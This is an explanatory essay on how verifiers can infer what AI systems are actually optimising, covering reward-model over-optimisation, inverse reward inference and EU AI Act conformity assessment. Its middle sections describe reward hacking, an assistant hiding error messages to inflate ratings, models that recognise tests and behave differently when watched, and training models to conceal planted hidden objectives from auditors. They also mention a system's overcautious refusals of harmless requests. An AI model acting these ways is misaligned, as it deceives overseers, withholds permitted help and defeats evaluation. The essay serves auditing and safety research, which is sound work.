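When p is 1, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ and a million allow at most 5.4σ, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by only 38%. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the divergence budget roughly in line with log(pM), because a larger budget risks over-optimisation and a smaller one wastes data.

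They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of up to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in performance. This fit is impressive because the theory assumes that comparisons provide no information about answers outside the data, yet developers train reward models to judge new answers. But the gold model replaced people here too, so the fit does not show how human raters' mistakes would change the result.

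Another remedy is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. In a toy example from *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model was accurate at first but quickly became less so as the policy changed. Retraining it with more weight on outputs the new policy was likely to produce made it more accurate near that policy, and three rounds led to an almost optimal result. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining on updated human feedback also slows over-optimisation, but with smaller gains each time. A verifier should at least measure accuracy again on outputs from the finished system, because it may no longer produce the kind of outputs used in the original measurement.

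### Causal confusion

A reward model can also learn to reward something that merely accompanied success in its training data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in three simulated tasks, in which a robot had to reach a target with its arm, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

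The researchers made trajectories by adding varying amounts of random behaviour to an expert's, then labelled pairs of them using each task's predefined true reward. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons and tested it on 1,770 others. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
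|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Poor training of the agents does not explain these failures. In the feeding task, the learned reward rated the worse behaviour higher, giving 277 to the agent trained on it and only 124 to the agent trained on the true reward.

Most of the feeding trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The reward model therefore learned to favour a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, rather than a distance near zero. Signed distance becomes negative behind the head, so the agent moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it. In the reaching task, faster joint movement was associated with slightly higher rewards in the data, and the agent folded its arm and spun. The test pairs came from the same kinds of trajectory as the training pairs, so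 they contained few examples that could expose either mistake.

Removing irrelevant features such as joint speed helped greatly in the reaching task but not in the feeding task, because there the reward model misused a relevant feature, the distance to the mouth. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, removing the food particles from the reward model's input reduced success from 97% to 4%. An agent trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without the food particles in its input.

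Higher accuracy did not reliably mean better behaviour. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. Rewards learned from noisy preferences had a smaller EPIC distance from the true reward on the training data than those learned from perfect preferences, but a larger distance on the states that the trained agents visited. The researchers also penalised the agent for leaving the training data, but the penalty relied on a second learned model, and the agent exploited that model too and performed even worse.

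These experiments used simulated preferences, so they leave out any mistakes real raters would make, but they show that causal confusion can occur without such mistakes. A verifier can look for causal confusion by changing one feature at a time, for example by showing raters a spoon behind someone's head, but she has to think of each case first.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

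People can judge every pair carefully and still reward the wrong behaviour if they don't see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software. The rater sees only a log, and the assistant can keep error messages out of it.

Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and that success is worth 6, a failure with an error message −4, a failure with the message suppressed −5, and doing nothing 0. Leaving error messages on is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 on average, while suppressing them is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5. But when the log is empty, the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or did nothing. If she puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10%, she values an empty log at −0.5, and suppressing errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75.

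A reward learned from her ratings therefore favours suppression, and would do so as long as she thought a hidden failure was less than 80% likely. Held-out accuracy would not reveal the problem if the raters who label the test pairs read the same logs.

Lang and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive inflation, in which a policy looks better than the truly best one while making raters overestimate it more. They define a second failure, overjustification, in which a policy sacrifices true reward to stop raters from underestimating it. For example, an assistant might fill the log with details the user does not want to prove that an installation worked. They prove that if the truly best policy does not look best to raters, any policy that does must show at least one of these failures. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that raters are Boltzmann-rational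 given their beliefs, and that the data are unlimited.

A better model of the raters solves only part of the problem. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have suppressed an error, so ratings determine only the average value of the two cases. A learned reward could assign a huge value to success with suppression, offset it with a low value for success without suppression, and still fit every rating. In four simulated cases, the standard method never found the best policy, while a method that knew the raters' beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues also prove that when no such ambiguity exists, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

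There is some evidence of the same problem with real raters. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which training on human preferences raised a language model's performance by 9.4 points as judged by human evaluators, while its true performance fell by 1.8. A verifier could reduce this risk by having some raters check the installed software or run the code themselves, even if that is too expensive to do for every comparison.

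### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Developers can also compare reward models on public benchmarks such as *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which contains 1,865 prompts, most of them from real conversations. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model in the paper averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on recognising answers that stay on topic but only 66.3% on recognising answers that follow precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the first RewardBench.

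Malik and colleagues based many of the labels in RewardBench 2 on checks of correctness rather than human preferences, because preferences are subjective. Programs check whether an answer followed a precise instruction, and labels for factual accuracy require two language models to give the same verdict. The researchers checked every maths problem by hand. The benchmark is therefore a better test of whether a reward model identifies correct answers than of whether its scores reflect what users want.

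Benchmarks that rely on human labels have to handle disagreement between annotators. For *OSReward* (2026), which tests reward models for agents that operate computers, three annotators independently judged each recorded run and wrote down their reasons, and experienced reviewers settled disagreements. The work took about 800 hours. In *RideWay* (2026), two annotators agreed on which agent had worked more efficiently in 18 of 23 pairs (78%). With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 17 points. An automatic efficiency score agreed with one annotator on only 52% of the pairs and with the other on 61%.

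A benchmark is useful to a verifier if its scores predict how systems built on a reward model will behave. Malik and colleagues found a close relationship between the two when 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 answers. *PRMB* (2026) examined the same use of reward models in counselling dialogues, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested whether reward models can adapt to individual users. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons, and measured the performance of language models trained with those reward models.

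| Benchmark | Use of the reward model | Correlation with results | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Choosing the best answer | 0.87 | Malik and colleagues |
| RewardBench 2 | Choosing the best counselling reply | 0.63 | *PRMB* |
| Personalized RewardBench | Choosing the best answer | 0.26 | *Personalized RewardBench* |
| Personalized RewardBench | Training a language model | 0.37 | *Personalized RewardBench* |
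| RewardBench 2 | Training a language model | 0.38 | *R-Align* |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because some compare scores and others compare rankings, and each study measured results differently. In the last study, the correlation rose to 0.92 when the score also included whether the reward model's stated reasons were sound. But on another benchmark in that study, all the reward models were between 73% and 76% accurate, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation.

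A reward model's benchmark score is a better guide to how well it chooses among finished answers than to how well it works in training. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with 17 different reward models. Those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good results if they suited the language model. Results were much worse when a reward model had a different base model from the language model or had learned from a different kind of prompt, even if its benchmark score was high. This fits the earlier calculation, since training can move a language model towards text that the reward model has rarely seen.

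Earlier benchmarks had similar problems. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models on the first RewardBench, higher scores correlated with worse results after training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter reward model encouraged ever longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. It concluded that such weaknesses matter more for training than the benchmark score does.

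### Fragile agreement and separate pass marks

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask what agreement with human judgements guarantees when an agent optimises without limit. In their simplest model, the world has finitely many states, and an agent passes a test if it values all but a set fraction of them exactly as people do. If people consider no state perfect, a test that allows even one disagreement can pass an agent that will bring about the worst state. Their example is a railway junction with two switches, which have four possible settings. The agent agrees with people about three settings but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains collide. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, so an agent could agree with people about 99.9% of them and still choose a fatal one.

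The result is less severe if people consider some states perfect, because the agent must then misjudge all of those and at least one more. But Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world no test of this kind is strict enough, because an agent can always overvalue a tiny region around the worst state. An agent that cares about everything people care about can still fail if it makes different trade-offs between those things. For example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

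These theorems show that dangerous agents can pass, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say their continuous example is not natural. They recommend limiting optimisation, for instance with quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options. In the history example, choosing from the top 10% of answers would produce an invented source 5% of the time and an average true reward of about 0.85, slightly better than picking the best of ten. Choosing from the top 1% would produce an invented source half the time and an average true reward of about zero.

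The separate pass marks that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose could help catch rare failures such as the invented sources. A requirement to cite only real sources could have its own set of test questions, designed to elicit invented ones. Whether the system passes that requirement would then depend on the 1%.

They also offer a simpler certificate than the estimate described in the first section. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and a verifier wants to detect systems that miss the pass mark by more than 0.1 on more than 5% of requirements. She draws 120 requirements at random, tests each on 35 fresh cases, and accepts the system only if it passes all 120. She will accept a system that bad at most 5% of the time. A good system may still fail by chance, especially if it only just meets some of the pass marks.

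Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a training method that repeatedly gives more weight to the requirements a system is failing. They prove that a random mixture of the resulting models meets every training requirement on average, if some single model could meet them all by a margin and the learner comes close to the best model for any weighting. With 100 requirements and a usable margin of 0.1, the theorem requires about 24,000 rounds for 95% confidence, each with a newly trained model.

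The theorem about training covers only requirements in the training set, so the verifier has to draw new ones. Her certificate assumes that the developer stopped changing the system before the test and that she drew the requirements from a population that represents what people want. Even if that population includes a requirement about invented sources, that requirement could be among the 5% that the certificate allows the system to fail.

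## Inferring what a deployed system optimises from its behaviour

A reward model can pass the checks described so far while the system trained on it pursues something else. A verifier may also lack access to the reward model because the developer keeps it private. In either case, she can apply IRL to the system's behaviour instead of a person's.

### Fitting a reward to a change in behaviour

Auditors usually compare a tuned language model with a baseline, such as the same model before reinforcement learning. They give both models the same prompts, treat the tuned model's answers as preferred to the baseline's, and fit a reward function to these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula or a similar one. The pairs show only how tuning changed the model, because no person has expressed a preference between the answers.

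This works well if tuning maximised a reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the baseline. Rearranging the last section's formula for the best policy under this penalty then gives the reward as

R(x, y) = λ log(π_tuned(y|x) / π_base(y|x)) + c(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and c(x) is an unknown constant for each prompt. Suppose the baseline answers complaints politely half the time and curtly the other half, while the tuned model is polite 90% of the time. With λ at 1, a polite answer is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more than a curt one. With λ at 0.1 it is worth 0.22 more. The behaviour leaves the units open, as it did for the cake eater.

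The formula also assigns a reward to any change in behaviour, whatever caused it. In supervised fine-tuning, for example, a model learns to reproduce expert answers without a specified reward. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that this training is equivalent, under standard assumptions, to a form of IRL, and recovers a reward for every token (a word or part of a word) from the resulting model. A reward obtained this way summarises how the model changed, but it may not predict what the model will do in new situations.

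Behaviour that the two models share cancels out in the comparison. If both flatter users equally often, say in 30% of their answers, the ratio of their probabilities of flattery is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the fitted reward gives flattery no weight.

### Tests with a known reward

Researchers test the method by tuning a model on a known reward and trying to recover that reward from the model's outputs. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) began this line of work with two very small models. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimated a range of possible rewards instead of a single one. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tried to recover five different reward models and to identify which features of an answer each one rewards.

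| Study | Size of the audited models | Known reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | 70 and 410 million parameters | Toxicity classifier | Classified 84.2% and 88.5% of test sentences correctly |
| Bou and colleagues | 70 million to 8 billion | Toxicity classifier | Told tuned from baseline answers in 75.2% of pairs (1 billion) and 77.3% (8 billion) |
| Beigi and colleagues | 7 billion | Five reward models | Agreed with the known reward on 83.8 to 87.8% of pairs |

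The percentages measure different things, so they do not show which method is best. All the models are far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

Joselowitz and colleagues trained a single linear layer to score sentences from a model's internal representations of them, with an extra penalty whenever a toxic sentence scored higher than a non-toxic one. On 500 test sentences, the inferred reward classified toxicity slightly more accurately than the classifier that had served as the true reward. It was therefore not a faithful copy of that classifier, because a faithful copy would have made the same mistakes. In a smaller demonstration, the researchers compared only the tuned model's non-toxic outputs with the baseline's toxic ones. They thus sorted the outputs by the objective they were trying to infer, which an auditor who did not know the objective could not do.

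Joselowitz and colleagues' procedure produced 60 reward functions, one after each pass through the data. Eight performed similarly well but scored sentences differently. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. All 60 came from one system tuned on one reward, so these differences show that its outputs are consistent with more than one reward function. They are not evidence of how people's preferences differ, although the researchers consider the variety a strength because each function might reflect a different human preference.

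### When a posterior shrinks around the wrong answer

Bou and colleagues represent the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features taken from the language model's internal representation of a text. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights centred on zero, and update it using pairs of answers from the tuned and baseline models to get a posterior. They divide the pairs into five rounds and use each round's posterior as the prior for the next. If the posterior narrows, fewer rewards remain plausible, and they take this as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking.

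In one comparison on a model with a billion parameters, the log determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, a measure of the posterior's volume, was −196 after one round of inference and −897 after five. Accuracy on pairs was 76.0% after one round and 75.2% after five, so the narrower range of rewards predicted no better. The log determinant adds up small changes across many weights. With 2,048 features, the width of this model's internal representation, the difference means that the standard deviation of a typical weight was about 16% smaller. Dividing the data into rounds cannot resolve any ambiguity, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior from five batches as from one. Any extra contraction must come from additional pairs or from the approximation used to calculate the posterior.

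A posterior can also narrow around the wrong reward. Suppose a developer has trained a system not to insult people, and an auditor models its reward using only the number of swear words. In 80% of her pairs, the tuned model's answer has one fewer swear word than the baseline's, and in the other 20% it has one more. With a nearly flat prior, the posterior centres on a penalty of ln 4, or about 1.39, per swear word. Its standard deviation falls from 0.25 after 100 pairs to 0.025 after 10,000. The auditor is now almost certain that swearing is penalised, although the training reward did not depend on it. Her predictions will be wrong in friendly conversations where both the users and the system swear.

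An auditor with thousands of features is less likely to miss one entirely. But the same error can occur when the true reward is not a weighted sum, for example if it penalises swearing only when it is aimed at someone. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that linear rewards are restrictive for complex behaviour, that poor features can hide the structure of a task, and that using a classifier as ground truth may limit how far their results generalise.

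The classifier is also limited as ground truth because the researchers used it as the training reward, so recovering it shows only that the method can reconstruct a training objective. If the system had learned a different objective that coincided with low toxicity on the training prompts, the inferred reward could match the classifier on those prompts and still be wrong about what the system pursues on others.

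The posterior helps identify inputs on which the auditor should not trust the inferred reward. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, reward uncertainty was higher for an affected answer than for a clean one 86 to 88% of the time. A toxicity score alone distinguished the two 55 to 58% of the time, close to guessing.

They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this uncertainty and how far an answer's features lie from the training data. Much of that correlation follows from how the uncertainty is calculated. In their approximation, the variance of an answer's score is the sum of each weight's variance times its squared feature, so unusual features raise the variance even if all the weights are centred on the wrong values. In the swearing example, an answer with ten swear words would look ten times as uncertain as an answer with one, and a friendly answer with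 one swear word would not be flagged.

### Retraining as a check

All three teams also retrained the baseline on the inferred reward to see whether it would behave like the original tuned model.

In Joselowitz and colleagues' smaller model, the probability of toxic output was 12.4% before tuning, 6.7% after tuning on the true reward and 6.2% after tuning on the inferred reward. In the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The match in the larger model is weak evidence because tuning on the true reward had barely changed its toxicity.

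The check is most useful for exposing rewards that an optimiser can exploit. When Bou and colleagues trained a model on the reward inferred after the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds led to fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. Accuracy on pairs might not have revealed this difference, because a reward model can be 99% accurate and still lead to bad answers.

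Beigi and colleagues fitted their reward by training a network to pick out one answer from the tuned model mixed with four from the baseline. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 across the five reward models, although they claim at least 0.89 for all five in the paper's introduction. In a comparison of methods, the true reward averaged 2.15 for the baseline, 4.55 for the tuned model and 4.41 for the retrained model, which recovered about 94% of the improvement. GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's answers to the tuned model's 48% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference, compared with 38.5% for a model trained only to imitate the tuned model's answers.

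Successful retraining shows that the inferred reward can reproduce the tuned behaviour from the same baseline, on similar prompts and with the same training method, but many other rewards could do so too. The rewards in both columns of the Home-Shop table would pass this check while the shop was open, although an agent trained on one of them would keep setting out after it closed. Beigi and colleagues accept this ambiguity and say that they need only a reward that faithfully explains the observed change in behaviour. That is a reasonable aim for repairing a known fault, but a verifier would still not know what the system will do elsewhere.

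Their repair method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into a small number of active features. They apply it to the inferred reward model, so that each score becomes a sum of contributions from separate features. They collect answers known to exploit the reward and flag any feature whose contribution to the scores of these answers is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. For a system that gave needlessly long answers, they found 22 such features, which they grouped under elaboration, restatement, caveats and padding. Penalising the flagged features in an overcautious system reduced its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while its refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

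Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the fault. It can therefore help an auditor explain a problem she has already noticed, but if she does not suspect an objective, she will have no examples of it to label.

### Objectives that a test cannot separate

These audits assume that a system follows the same policy when an auditor collects its outputs as in ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro asks what behavioural tests can establish without that assumption.

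His framework starts with an evaluation regime, which specifies the finite set of interactions that a tester can observe. The system may receive a signal Z that is correlated with being tested, such as a standard opening instruction or an unusually tidy format. It is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on such a signal, even if it has no concept of a test. Two hypotheses about its objective are normatively indistinguishable under a regime if every possible set of test results has the same probability under both.

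The theorem has three conditions:

- The tester observes behaviour only in a finite set of interactions.
- The system's policy can depend on Z.
- There are two hypotheses whose policies match throughout the test but differ outside it.

Under these conditions, no test within that regime can tell the two hypotheses apart, however many conversations it includes. The probability of a recorded conversation is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and the system's replies. These probabilities are the same under both hypotheses, so the probability of every recorded conversation is too.

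The third condition nearly assumes the conclusion, so the theorem's practical importance depends on whether such pairs of hypotheses are realistic. Santos-Grueiro argues that they are, because a finite test does not constrain behaviour outside the test. He also fine-tuned a small open language model to demonstrate that such a policy can exist in practice, but this does not show that ordinary training tends to produce one.

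One example of the problem uses simulated agents that cross a bridge over lava. Every test map has guard rails, but only half of the maps in real use do. One agent always takes the safe path, while the other takes a risky short cut when there are few guard rails.

| Agent | Failures in testing | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the safe path | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the short cut without guard rails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

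The testing figures are indistinguishable even after 100,000 simulated episodes. But a tester who removed the guard rails from a few test maps would have found the problem almost at once. The theorem applies to a fixed regime, and changing a suspected cue creates a new regime. Testers can still miss cues they have not thought of changing.

Santos-Grueiro leaves open whether a system that passes behavioural tests is deceptive, and does not claim that such tests are useless. Without familiar cues, the system may become unreliable or may pursue a different objective. These two cases look the same during the test, and the theorem covers both. Brown and colleagues avoid the problem in their short tests only by assuming that the robot is rational and answers truthfully.

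He also derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between testing and use:

V ≤ √(2I).

V is the largest difference between tests and real cases in the probability of any set of actions. I is the mutual information, in nats, between what the system observes and whether it is being tested. If tests and real cases are equally common and the only cue is right 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and V is at most 10 percentage points. If the cue is right 90% of the time, V is at most 86 points.

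A system can have a serious fault even when the limit is low on average. Suppose 1% of real conversations contain something that never appears in tests. Then I is only about 0.003, which limits V to 8 points, but the system could behave badly in all of those conversations and never in a test.

### How often systems recognise a test

Language models can often recognise tests. Needham and colleagues found that models distinguish tests from real use significantly better than chance, even without explicit markers (cited in Santos-Grueiro, 2026, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*).

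*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, found two sources of bias in earlier measurements of how well models can tell tests from real use. Its benchmark combines tests used in developers' current safety reports with a range of real conversations. The first source of bias is which model wrote the replies in the real conversations, which accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the measurements and could change which models ranked as most aware. The second is the question used to ask a model for its judgement, because a question that works well for one model can give results near chance for another.

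A score near chance may therefore mean that the tester asked the wrong question. The score also cannot give the value of I in Santos-Grueiro's formula, because his limit depends on all the information available to the system, and a measured recognition rate shows only how much of that information one method drew out.

The measured rate of test awareness also depends on how testers count. Suppose an automated tester goes back and tries a different message whenever a system remarks that it seems to be in a test, and one of the three resulting versions of the conversation contains the remark. The rate is 100% if testers count a remark in any version, 33% if they average across versions, and 0% if they count only the last version and the remark was in an earlier one.

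Recognising a test matters for verification only if it changes what the system does. Developers have begun to study this by suppressing internal signals associated with evaluation awareness and repeating the test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists such experiments in scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving and in longer audits. In Claude Opus 4.6, a language model released in February 2026, suppressing these signals modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the system's operator, but had limited effects on other tests, according to a passage from Anthropic's report quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

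Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more likely to assist with misuse in real conditions than the tests suggest. Or it may recognise misuse partly by noticing that a request looks like a test, in which case it would do the same with real requests. thezvi remarks that finding out which is right should not be very difficult. Researchers could suppress the signals while the model answers genuine harmful requests from past use. If it refused fewer of those too, the second explanation would become more plausible.

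According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report, internal measurements indicated that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was aware of being evaluated in about 29% of audit scenarios. Suppressing these signals again increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without it.

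The summary suggests that behaviour in the remaining 71% of scenarios is a more reliable guide. This holds only if the internal measurement misses few cases of awareness and those scenarios include the situations that matter most. They may not include them, because a scenario in which a system could do great harm unnoticed may look like a test.

### What internals and training data add

Santos-Grueiro proposes recording a system's internal activity as well as its answers. Two systems that give the same answers throughout a test may compute them differently, for example if only one of them checks for guard rails. An auditor who can see this difference can distinguish between hypotheses that fit the same answers. She still has to know what the internal activity represents, just as the code for the two versions of Alice the poker player was informative only if its variables were labelled correctly.

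A common tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict some fact from another model's internal activity. If a probe can predict whether a conversation is a test, that information is present in the system's activity, though the system may not use it. A probe can also fail when the information is there, because it may be in a form the probe cannot detect.

Santos-Grueiro's second paper shows that changes in a model's behaviour need not match changes in what probes can read. He trained two open models to make internal cues about testing harder for probes to read, and studied the effect on three deliberately created faults: agreeing with a user's scientific errors, writing insecure code in response to a trigger, and leaking memorised data. The training could suppress all three faults without a measurable loss of usefulness. With the scientific errors, one model's behaviour improved at about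 the point where the probe stopped working. With the insecure code, behaviour improved although the probe could still read the cue. In some repetitions, a fault disappeared and then returned as the training pressure increased. An auditor who relied on the probe alone could therefore reject a system whose fault was gone, and Santos-Grueiro stresses that a probe's failure to read the cue does not prove alignment either.

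Training data can reveal what a system could have learned. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in reward models, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them this. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included searching the data, provoking revealing answers and examining internal features with sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective. There were too few teams to tell how much each kind of access contributed, but the result suggests that access to more than a model's answers can make a hidden objective much easier to find. The next section covers whether outside auditors have a legal right to such access.

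Asking a system about its objective is less promising. *AuditBench* (2026), which evaluates auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours, includes instructions for rewriting any answer that admits to or hints at a planted behaviour so that it reads like an ordinary assistant's. A model trained on such answers could keep the behaviour without revealing it when asked.

When researchers plant an objective in a system, they can measure how often auditors find it. But planted objectives may be easier to find than those that arise by accident. A developer who plants one usually leaves documents or examples that describe it, whereas an accidental objective may come from millions of ordinary ratings, none of which looks suspicious. The Amazon hiring tool, for instance, learned its bias from ordinary résumés. Auditors' success rate on planted objectives is a poor guide to how likely they are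 to miss an objective in a system like that.

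## Whether such evidence can support conformity assessment

The EU AI Act defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. High-risk systems include those for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and border control, and some that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. The requirements cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The assessment is not meant to determine what objective a system has learned.

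Many of these requirements are relative to a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This is the declared objective discussed in the first section. Article 9 requires providers to test a system before it goes on sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have set in advance to suit the intended purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions. Neither article sets a numerical threshold, so each provider has to justify its own.

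### Who does the checking

The European Commission's *Article 43* page, in its online edition of the Act, lists two main routes for providers. Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system and documentation, and no outsider takes part. Under the other route, the checking is done by a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated.

| Type of system | Route |
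|---|---|
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | Notified body |
| The rest of Annex III, including recruitment, education and credit scoring | Internal control |
| Regulated products | The procedure in that product's own law |

The Commission can extend the notified-body route to the rest of Annex III, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

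According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body examines the technical documentation and, where relevant to its task, gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It gets access to the models and their parameters only if this is necessary, it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking, and it makes a reasoned request. Trade-secret law still applies.

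An auditor looking for a hidden objective would want the model's weights early in the assessment. The teams that found the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' experiment had the weights, but a notified body may never see them. The Annex refers to "training and trained models", which might include a reward model that the provider used only during training, but it does not mention reward models by name.

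For a recruitment system, none of these access rights apply before sale, because no notified body is involved. After sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and data sets, and in some cases the source code. If the same company made the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises the system. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act, lets that office order a company to give access to its system and explain it.

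### The declared purpose and the learned objective

The technical documentation must describe "what the system is designed to optimise for", according to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a statement of a system's objective. The provider of a CV-ranking system could truthfully write that it designed the system to predict which applicants recruiters would shortlist. But this describes what the provider trained the system to do, not what the system learned to rely on. Amazon's hiring tool would have fitted the same description even though it marked down CVs that mentioned women's chess clubs.

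Other parts of Annex IV help more. Providers must give the reasons and assumptions behind their main design choices, which would arguably include an assumption that recruiters choose rationally. They must also explain how they obtained and labelled the data, why their performance metrics are appropriate, how accurate the system is for specific groups, and which unintended outcomes they can foresee. An assessor could use this material to find a serious mismatch without deciding what the system's objective is.

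The declared purpose also determines which systems count as high-risk. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, a system falls outside Annex III if its intended purpose matches none of the uses listed there. A provider can't avoid the high-risk classification simply by calling a CV ranker a "document sorter" in its technical file, because its sales materials also help define the intended purpose. The draft guidelines also treat several systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person.

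One new rule applies even to systems whose providers never intended the harm. The final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page reproduces, bans systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers a system designed for something else if its design or training makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks adequate safeguards. An investigator can establish this by reproducing the images, so even this rule depends on the system's behavior rather than its objective.

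### Dates and changes after the Omnibus

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the requirements for Annex III high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems in regulated products, the requirements now apply from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 43, but the requirements that a conformity assessment would check do not apply until those dates.

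Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A CV ranker that goes on sale in 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without any conformity assessment. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining such a system on new recruiting decisions would count as a significant design change.

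| Provision | What the Omnibus changed |
|---|---|
| Articles 9 and 15, Annexes IV, VI and VII | Nothing in their wording |
| Article 10, on data | Moved the rules on using sensitive data to detect bias to a new Article 4a |
| Article 11, on documentation | Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may use a simplified form |
| Article 17, on quality management | Extended allowances for small companies to slightly larger ones |
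| Article 43, on products | Added the quality management system to what the assessment covers |
| Article 72, on monitoring after sale | Replaced a binding template for the monitoring plan with guidance, due by 2 September 2027 |

For regulated products, the Commission can also limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 where the product's own law already gives equivalent protection. It has to specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

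### What the standards cover so far

The Act gives no numbers and few methods, so much depends on harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

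EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete this process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that it gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17. That legal effect is narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests in saying that the standard "changes everything". Article 17 concerns how a provider organises its work, so a company could follow every procedure in the standard and still sell a ranker that has learned the wrong objective.

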